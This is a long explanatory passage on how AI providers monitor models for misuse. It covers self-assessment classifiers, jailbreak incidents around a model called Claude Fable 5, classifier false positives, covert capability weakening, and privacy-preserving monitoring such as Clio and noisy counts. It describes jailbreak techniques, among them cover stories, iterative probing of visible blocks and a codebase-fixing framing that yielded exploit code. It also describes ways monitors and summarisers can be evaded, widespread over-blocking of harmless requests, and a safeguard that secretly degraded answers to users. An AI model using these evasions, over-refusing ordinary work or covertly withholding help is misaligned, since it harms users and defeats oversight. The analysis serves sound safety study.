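At a false-positive rate of 1%, a large service would have far too many false alarms for people to read. To keep the number manageable, Anthropic's system groups each day's flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team, 凤凰网 reports.

As a hypothetical example of why this helps, suppose 500,000 accounts each send 20 harmless exchanges a day, and each exchange has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. Only about 500 accounts would have three or more flags on the same day. The true number would be higher because real false alarms are not independent; a crime novelist or a security researcher may trigger several in a row. The rule also has to account for how much traffic an account sends. A business customer with 100,000 harmless exchanges a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, so a rule that only counted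 flags would keep it on the list permanently.

Grouping works best when one account does a great deal of harm. In one investigation, self-assessment led Anthropic to one business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026 it led to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate scams that begin by winning the victim's trust. Anthropic's other tools had missed some of the misuse that self-assessment found. Attackers who spread their requests over many accounts would be much harder to find this way.

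These discoveries are stronger evidence than the percentages because investigators examined the accounts and found real misuse, rather than relying on another classifier's output. But the company chose which successes to publish and didn't report how many investigations found nothing. There is also no way to count the campaigns that nobody detected.

Zhang and colleagues add that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. One way to do this would be to collect conversations that self-assessment flags but a live classifier passes, have people check them, and use the confirmed ones as training examples. The type of harm and the written reason would help reviewers sort these cases.

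### What agreement with a stronger classifier can prove

The 78% is the rate at which self-assessment agrees with the stronger classifier's flags, not its true-positive rate. If the stronger classifier correctly flags 600 of 1,000 harmful conversations, self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 468. That 78% agreement is compatible with a true-positive rate anywhere from 47%, if self-assessment misses the other 400, to 87%, if it catches them all. In the second case, the test would count those 400 as false alarms.

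Shared blind spots make the lower end more plausible than it would be for two unrelated classifiers. Claude learned its assessments from a stronger Anthropic model, and the test measures agreement with a stronger classifier. 凤凰网 lists this among the method's limits, since a student model is unlikely to detect a harm that its teacher misses. Human labels on a random audit sample would give an independent check, at least for common kinds of misuse.

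Self-assessment may also flag failed attacks more often than successful ones, which an average would not show. Conversations in which Claude refused are probably easy to flag because the refusal is in the text. Suppose Claude refused in 80% of the harmful conversations, and self-assessment flagged 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. The overall rate would still be 78%. Each assessment records whether Claude refused, so an operator can calculate the two rates separately. The rate for conversations in which Claude did not refuse matters far more for finding new jailbreaks.

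### Can a jailbroken model judge its own conversation?

That second rate bears on the most obvious objection to the method. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small external classifier has weaker comprehension but is isolated from the prompt that jailbroke the main model. Self-assessment queries the same model with the manipulative text still in its context. It works only if the request for an assessment overrides the attacker's framing, which O'Shei calls a circular dependency.

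Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. The company trained Claude specifically to make these assessments, and the method has found misuse that independent classifiers missed. Helping with a request and recognising it as harmful are different tasks, so a prompt that gets a model to help doesn't necessarily prevent it from recognising the harm. For example, a model given a cover story about routine office work may write password-stealing software and still report afterwards that it did so.

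But an experiment with self-assessment as a live block supports O'Shei's worry, since attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that attackers can see which attempts were blocked and keep changing the prompt until one passes. With enough feedback, attackers can evidently find many prompts that defeat both the model's refusal and its later assessment.

Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, so the user gets the normal reply and never learns the result. This removes the feedback but lets the harmful reply through, so, like rapid response, it is better suited to misuse that requires many exchanges, such as running a scam. An attacker might guess that the check exists and add text aimed at the assessment, but wouldn't know whether it worked. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check. The operator could then look for disagreements between them,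 since a successful jailbreak might lead the model to rate a flagged conversation as harmless.

### OpenAI's monitoring and incident response

OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, but its first stage detects a topic rather than an attack. Cunningham and colleagues cite its GPT-5 documentation, which describes a fast classifier that decides only whether an exchange concerns biology and a second classifier, which uses more compute, that examines those that do. A topic is easier to recognise than a jailbreak, but the share of traffic escalated also rises when more people ask about biology for ordinary reasons, such as exams, so it is a poor sign of attack. A jailbreak that disguises the topic could also avoid the second stage.

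By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before a public release, the company examines alerts from its employees' use of the model, and outside parties test the protections against misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, divides its response to critical safety incidents into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, an incident can begin with an automated alert, an employee's concern or a user's complaint. A team then establishes its cause, scope and impact, and contains it.

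These descriptions of procedure can't show how well the monitoring detects attacks, but they do make clear what investigators need from the logs. To establish the scope of a new jailbreak, for instance, investigators need to find every earlier exchange in which someone used it, including those that raised no alarm at the time.

An incident at Anthropic shows how difficult it is to monitor classifiers when records are missing. A setting meant only for internal use stopped the company's classifiers from blocking anything in outside contractors' chats and turned off the logging of flags, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these contractors before April 2026.

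The company still had the transcripts, so it ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the review would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to recognise.

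A simple chart of flag counts could have exposed the fault much sooner. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's final system, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 flags, and traffic that includes red-teaming should produce more. Cunningham and colleagues warn from their own experience that software faults can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. Operators should therefore set alarms for too few flags as well as too many, separately for each product and customer group. They should also regularly send a known harmful test prompt through each route to confirm that the flag reaches the log.

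## The launch and re-release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on June 12 and brought it back on July 1. That summer, the company had to adjust the model's safeguards while users complained about false alarms and the US government worried about a jailbreak.

### A wide safety margin

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted partners because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's replies to train a competing model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, describes a design for cybersecurity much like the two-stage system Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

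When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, automatically answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason code by default, but they can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Falling back to an older model harms an honest user less than a refusal does, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging requests. Under Elkan's rule, if missing an attack is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the threshold is a 1% probability of attack. If falling back is a tenth as bad as refusing, the threshold drops to about 0.1%.

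Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block in order to miss fewer harmful ones. In the table of five invented exchanges near the beginning, the lower threshold creates such a margin, because it blocks the administrator's question in order to catch the disguised attack. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch, but its diagrams have no scale, so outsiders can't tell how wide it is.

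The margin can also limit what a jailbreak achieves. Suppose a new way of wording requests lowers every score by 0.2. An attack that used to score 0.85 now passes if the threshold is 0.7, but is still blocked if it is 0.4. At the lower threshold, the only requests that newly pass are those that used to score between 0.4 and 0.6, many of them harmless. Anthropic calls a jailbreak that reaches only this zone "minor". But a jailbreak may lower some scores more than others, and one that takes a dangerous request from 0.95 to 0.01 gets it past either threshold.

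Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that can also be legitimate security work, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They should allow plainly benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk uses, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find. Much of the margin is in this group, where the classifiers also block a large fraction of requests.

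### How often the classifiers triggered

Anthropic announced on the day of release that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most of the data behind this figure presumably came from testing before the release.

Complaints about false alarms began immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, although Fable 5 soon answered it normally. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects several results from outside testers whose tests also triggered the classifiers. A smaller test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

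| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a set of ten general tests | About 8% |
| Anthropic, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Attempts at coding tasks | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| MMLU test | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
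| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures don't contradict one another, because they count different things. Suppose a service has 1,000 sessions of 20 exchanges each, and 50 of the sessions (5%) include a fallback. If each of those 50 sessions has only one fallback, fallbacks affect 50 of 20,000 exchanges, or 0.25%. If the 50 users are biology students and every question they ask causes a fallback, the share of exchanges rises to 5%, while the share of sessions is still 5%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody has yet decided which of the flagged requests were harmless. The 5% also isn't comparable with the 0.05% that Anthropic's classifiers flagged on Sonnet 4.5, because that is a share of exchanges and those classifiers covered far fewer subjects.

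How often the classifiers trigger in a test depends on the choice of tasks. A long task gives them more chances to trigger, and on Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the attempt after a single flag. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that benchmark, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

In the MMLU test, the block rate depended heavily on the subject. The test used 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% therefore reflects the mix of subjects, and a different mix could have given anything from 0% to 100%. The test's main finding, that the classifiers blocked high-school biology more often than virology, is also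 uncertain. If the true rates were equal, a gap of four or more questions would arise about one time in ten.

These blocks were errors in the sense that the questions were harmless. But Anthropic later explained that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a reviewer who compared the classifier's outputs with the company's rules would have found few mistakes.

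With the fallback, the blocks lowered performance much less. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and at 56% when flagged questions counted as failures.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic described a further safeguard in the 319-page system card but not in its launch announcement. It has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still reply, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without notifying the user, through methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or fine-tuning a small part of the model.

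Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. The safeguard would alter about 30% of their exchanges if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they sent 1%.

The revised system card reports that early prototypes of this weakening method caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress, partly with internal probes, and found no increase in the version it released.

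Critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared it would harm research on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked why Anthropic hadn't used the kind of visible classifier it used for other subjects, and said he could no longer trust the model in his own field.

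Anthropic defended the restriction by saying it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore them. The company added in a statement to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it wanted to protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

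*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's reasons for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. Presumably the idea is that a threshold needs less of a safety margin if attackers can't find it by trial and error.

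Some evidence supports this argument. When Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block, attackers used the visible blocks to find prompts that passed. But the company chose visible fallbacks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where successful probing would be at least as dangerous, so the argument doesn't explain why AI development needed different treatment.

Late on June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic reversed the decision and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, but flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the change but felt it didn't fully restore trust.

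### What hidden intervention does to monitoring

Users can report a classifier's errors only if they notice them. Someone who gets a fallback notice after asking about protein can complain, and the operator can add the question to the classifier's training data as a harmless example. If the system instead weakens the reply without telling the user, they may blame the model, reword the question or accept a worse answer. A lack of complaints then doesn't show that the classifier is accurate. The 0.03% figure doesn't show this either, because it is only an expected flag rate.

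Hidden steering also makes other measurements harder to interpret. A drop in user ratings could come from the steering or from a fault in the model. Outside testers of Fable 5 could tell its answers from those of Opus 4.8 because Claude Code logged each fallback, but they would have had no such record of hidden steering.

An operator that hides an intervention therefore needs a way to find mistakes without relying on user complaints. It could log every intervention, generate replies without the intervention for a random sample of the affected requests, and have reviewers compare each pair of replies to judge how many requests the system should have left alone and how much worse the delivered replies were.

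Even with visible notices, an operator that tuned its threshold by complaints alone would keep raising it, because hardly anyone complains about missed attacks.

### Withdrawal and return

On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so through export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

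The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

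*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a less favourable account. It describes jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and says the order was issued because Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't show that the safeguards worked, because Anthropic's rules list exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

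Testing before the launch focused on broader failures. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results couldn't rule out a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the technique, and Peng and colleagues found that updates of this kind worked less well against altered versions of an attack.

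The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, which an operator would need to judge whether the change was worthwhile. In the example service with 10 million exchanges a day, a 0.1-percentage-point increase would cause 10,000 more fallbacks a day. If the technique really gave attackers almost nothing, the cost rule would justify few extra false alarms to stop it. But Anthropic was also trying to get its model back online, and the rule doesn't account for a government ban.

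### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

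Reviewers give a jailbreak four scores. The last column suggests where an operator could find the evidence.

| Criterion | A high score means | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Expert review of the output; the same task on other models |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of attack | Logged harm categories; tests with other requests |
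| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack | Number of failed attempts before each success |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Number of unconnected accounts using it; online forums |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if no quick fix exists or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 whatever its other scores would have been.

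Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, that would have been serious. The same output today would rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. An operator should therefore record the date of each rating and the tools reviewers used for comparison.

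By this rule, the Amazon jailbreak would probably also rate 0, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but Anthropic has an interest in a scale that supports its side of the dispute. The ratings would be more credible if outside reviewers tested the capability gain.

An operator could use the severity scale to correct a ranking based on flag counts. Suppose one jailbreak appears in 300 accounts but only reveals flaws that any scanner can find, while another appears in a single account and produces expert-level exploits for many kinds of target. The first would rank highest by flag count, but on the severity scale it would rate 0, well below the second. The second would still score low on discoverability if it took months of specialist work to find, but reviewers might want to raise its level because its presence in the logs proves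 that someone is already using it.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an older scheme for finding universal jailbreaks and testing whether the company's monitoring can detect them. A narrow finding like Amazon's fits the new programme better. The company is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

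An outside report includes a working example of the attack, which a statistical alarm does not. The operator can use the example to generate training data for a rapid update and to search stored traffic for earlier uses. Anthropic now keeps traffic for models of this class for 30 days.

### Relaxing the safeguards

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms or schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an older model (Opus 5 as of August).

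Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. It also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a policy change that allows users to look for software vulnerabilities. If, for example, 50 of every 100 earlier interventions had been for that purpose, a fall from 100 to 40 would mean that the other 50 had fallen only to 40, a 20% reduction for requests the policy change didn't affect.

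A lower fallback rate can come from a higher threshold, a more accurate classifier or a more permissive rule. Only a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without letting through more of what the old rules prohibited. To tell these causes apart, the operator has to run the old and new versions on the same labelled exchanges. Anthropic reports that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it published no before-and-after rates of missed attacks for either change.

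Anthropic abandoned the hidden safeguard in about a day and had a classifier for Amazon's technique within three weeks, while a more precise biology classifier took two months. Under pressure, blocking more requests was evidently faster than building a more precise classifier. A single launch can't show whether the wide margin prevented any attacks or whether a narrower one would have been enough, because nobody knows what would have happened at a different threshold. Anthropic could have partly tested this by running a higher threshold in shadow deployment and having reviewers read a sample of the requests that only the stricter live threshold blocked.

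## Monitoring without exposing users' conversations

Anthropic also changed its data retention rules when it launched Fable 5. Many businesses had used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and replies. From June 9, 2026, those that wanted Fable 5 had to let the provider store both for 30 days. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers".

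The rule exists because some attacks are visible only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who keeps rewording the same prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until a version gets through. A classifier that checks each variation without keeping a record of it can't link them. Larger operations are even harder to recognise from individual exchanges. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

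A log of scores and account codes could show that one account sent 300 requests in an hour, but not that they were 300 versions of the same question. Embeddings of the requests could show that they were similar, but storing embeddings instead of text can still expose what users wrote. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues reconstructed most short passages word for word from their embeddings.

Storing conversations puts users at risk because someone can steal the text, a court can order the company to hand it over, or an employee can read it out of curiosity. Almost all of the text comes from people who have done nothing wrong. In the example service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them attacks, a 30-day store would hold 300 million exchanges, of which 3,000 were attacks.

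### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026 to try to resolve this conflict for business customers, and opened it as a public beta in November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec's article describe how it works.

1. A customer's employee or software sends a request to Claude and gets a reply.
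2. The prompt and reply go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs that someone is using stolen credentials.
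4. When they find such a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", a file that contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team can collect it from its own storage or feed it into the software it already uses for security alerts.
5. The team investigates and decides what to do. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

Suppose a thief uses a bank programmer's stolen login to ask Claude 40 harmless-looking questions about the bank's payment software over three nights. Each question passes the live classifiers, but the automated systems detect the pattern and open a case. The bank's staff can look up the 40 questions in their own storage and ask the programmer whether she was working on those nights. This is an advantage of sending the case to the customer, since Anthropic's staff could not have asked her.

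The name "zero data retention" means less under EFS than it used to. Under the older arrangement, which Anthropic now calls "Legacy ZDR", no copy of a conversation remained unless the customer chose to save one. Under EFS, a copy remains in the customer's storage, and Anthropic's software (or the cloud provider's, on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service) can read it. The customer has to trust that this software passes on only the case. Anyone who broke into the customer's storage and obtained its keys could also read the conversations.

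Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features that stop working with EFS, including batch processing and the company's hosted agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the monitoring window is. If the window were three days, monitoring would miss an attacker who sends one request a week.

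### What Anthropic can no longer learn

The most important restriction for finding new jailbreaks is that Anthropic doesn't use the data to train its models or classifiers. Rapid response needs one example of a successful attack. If a new jailbreak appears only in the traffic of EFS customers, that example stays in their storage. A customer could presumably report it, but a bank may be unwilling to share a conversation that includes its code.

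The same is true of false alarms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists reducing them among the stated purposes of the 30-day rule, along with catching new jailbreaks. When the bank's staff close a case because the programmer was doing her job, they know the system made a mistake, but Anthropic doesn't have the conversation it would need to correct it. Anthropic's reviewers also can't label an audit sample of this traffic, so the company would have to estimate how many attacks it misses from other customers' requests, which may be quite different.

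An attack spread over many customers could also escape notice. Suppose a jailbreak circulates online and three employees at each of 40 companies try it once. If the automated systems analyse each company's storage separately, each analysis includes only three attempts, whereas a provider with all the text in one place could analyse all 120 together.

EFS also relies on the customer to act. That suits cases where the customer is the victim of a thief or a dishonest employee, but a company that is itself the attacker will not investigate its own Safety Case. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which makes it less likely that a customer is the attacker.

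OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the conversations can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under keys that the customer controls. The main difference is that OpenAI itself learns of a problem, through a narrow signal that identifies the type of activity but doesn't include the text. OpenAI could therefore count signals from many customers and notice that one type of misuse had doubled in a week, but it wouldn't know how the attackers had worded their prompts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, for which zero data retention was never available.

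### Summaries in place of conversations

A provider that does hold the text can still limit how much of it people read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only summaries of large groups of them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, who later tested the design, describe it as having four stages.

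First, a small language model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out identifying details. If Maria Lopez of Leeds asks for help contesting a parking fine, the description might be "user wants to contest a parking fine". The system then turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. It discards any cluster with too few users or too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example). A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Finally, another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more passes.

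Tamkin and colleagues used Clio for safety work as well as research. It exposed a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write search-engine spam. No single conversation looked like a serious violation, so checking each one separately would miss the pattern.

Clio has since become Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies with it. Its 2026 appendix lists them as groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR. Anthropic also published the cluster summaries.

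### How much private information survives

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) rebuilt Clio on their own computers and tried to extract medical information from it. They targeted invented conversations, which they mixed with real ones from WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to set its thresholds.

When the small Claude model wrote the first-stage descriptions of 100 medical conversations, 49% of them included the disease, 53% the patient's gender and 22% the age. A disease alone may not identify anyone, but someone who knows the patient can recognize them from their age, gender and symptoms together.

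In the attack, an outsider who knows a few facts about the target adds specially written conversations to the traffic, so that the system groups them with the target's conversation and reveals details of that conversation in the summary. To get those details, the attacker only has to read the published summaries.

The paper's main result is that the attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of cases, but that figure comes from a version of Clio built on Qwen models. On Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attack gave an answer in 17% of cases, and every answer was right. Success fell as the amount of traffic grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, the attack on the Claude version revealed the disease in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic runs Clio on millions, so the rate there may be lower still.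 But even a low rate leaves some people exposed, and Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system has to protect everyone in the data.

In Anthropic's own audit, outside testers failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider people who both plant conversations and read the results. Such attacks have become more plausible now that outside researchers can design studies and anyone can read the published summaries. They also found that the final privacy check by a language model missed major leaks. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access.

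A stealthier version of the attack may worry a safety team more than the leak. The researchers made the summariser produce text that resembled an ordinary request for help with a paper, and on most of the models they tested, the success rate fell only moderately or rose. An attacker might use the same weakness to make a cluster of jailbreaks look like requests for homework help. Analysts should therefore check some of the conversations behind a sample of summaries, including summaries that seem routine.

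An operator can also test its own summaries for leaks. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test that plants secret strings in made-up conversations. Any string that appears in a published summary must have leaked. The test is easy to repeat after each update, but it measures accidental copying and gives little evidence about deliberate attacks.

### Why hidden clusters can contain the attack

The minimum cluster size that protects individuals also hides rare events, including new jailbreaks when they first appear. Suppose attackers use a new method 300 times a day in the example service, and the operator runs a Clio-like system on a tenth of the traffic. A day's sample would contain about 30 of these attacks. If they formed their own cluster, the system would discard it for having fewer than 50 conversations. A week's sample would contain about 210, enough to show the cluster, but by then attackers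 would have used the method 2,100 times.

Attacks that use the same method may not form a cluster, because Clio usually describes what the user wants and leaves out the wording that makes a jailbreak work. Requests for password-stealing software, forged invoices and fake medical notes could all use the same cover story about routine office work, but Clio would put them in three separate clusters by subject. To find the method, the operator would need a second description of how the user presents the request, which Clio's design allows. Even then, the summary of a large cluster could fail to mention a handful of attacks inside it.

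Lowering the minimum size would reveal smaller attacks but expose more individuals. Anthropic addresses this by running two versions of Clio. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that staff can link results from the safety version to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised people may see those results. This is probably the right division for most operators, since the safety team needs to see 12 strange exchanges and the rest of the company does not. But it protects privacy through access rules, which users have to trust the company to enforce.

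### Adding noise to daily counts

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker already knows. The operator adds random noise to a figure before sharing it, which limits how much anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular account was in the data. A parameter, usually written ε, sets the strength of the guarantee. No result may be more than e^ε times as likely with an account's data as without it. With ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour's account was in the data could become at most 62% sure of it from the published figure.

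To apply this to the daily number of flags, the operator first limits how much one account can change it, say by counting at most five flags from each. The usual method then draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Its standard deviation is

√2 × (maximum flags per account) / ε

With a maximum of five and ε = 0.5, this is 1.41 × 5 / 0.5, or about 14.

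If a daily count of 5,000 flags follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is about 71. Adding the noise raises this only to about 72, because it is the variances that add. A rise of 300 flags is still 4.2 standard deviations above average. A cluster of 12 flags can't be reliably distinguished from the noise, which alone adds 12 or more on about 15% of days.

The noise affects small segments more than the total. The segment described earlier, with 50 flags a day, needed 22 extra flags to set off an alarm at three standard deviations without the noise, and needs about 48 with it. The operator can publish counts for 1,000 such segments with the same amount of noise in each, as long as every flag belongs to only one segment and each account's limit of five flags covers all segments combined. Publishing a second table that divides the same flags by product would weaken the privacy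 protection further.

Because of the limit per account, 300 extra flags are all counted if they come from 300 accounts, but they add at most 15 to the count if they come from three. Noisy counts are therefore suited to detecting a jailbreak that is spreading, but finding a persistent individual requires another method.

### The privacy budget

Each new release reveals a little more, because someone who sees many noisy counts can average out the noise. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. An account with flags every day for 30 days would have a total ε of 30 × 0.5 = 15, and a bound of e^15, which is more than three million, guarantees practically nothing. An account with flags on only one of those days would have a total of 0.5. The people whom the classifier flags constantly therefore have the weakest protection, and they may well be crime novelists or security researchers.

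| Plan for 30 days | ε per release | Standard deviation of the noise | Total ε for an account flagged daily |
|---|---|---|---|
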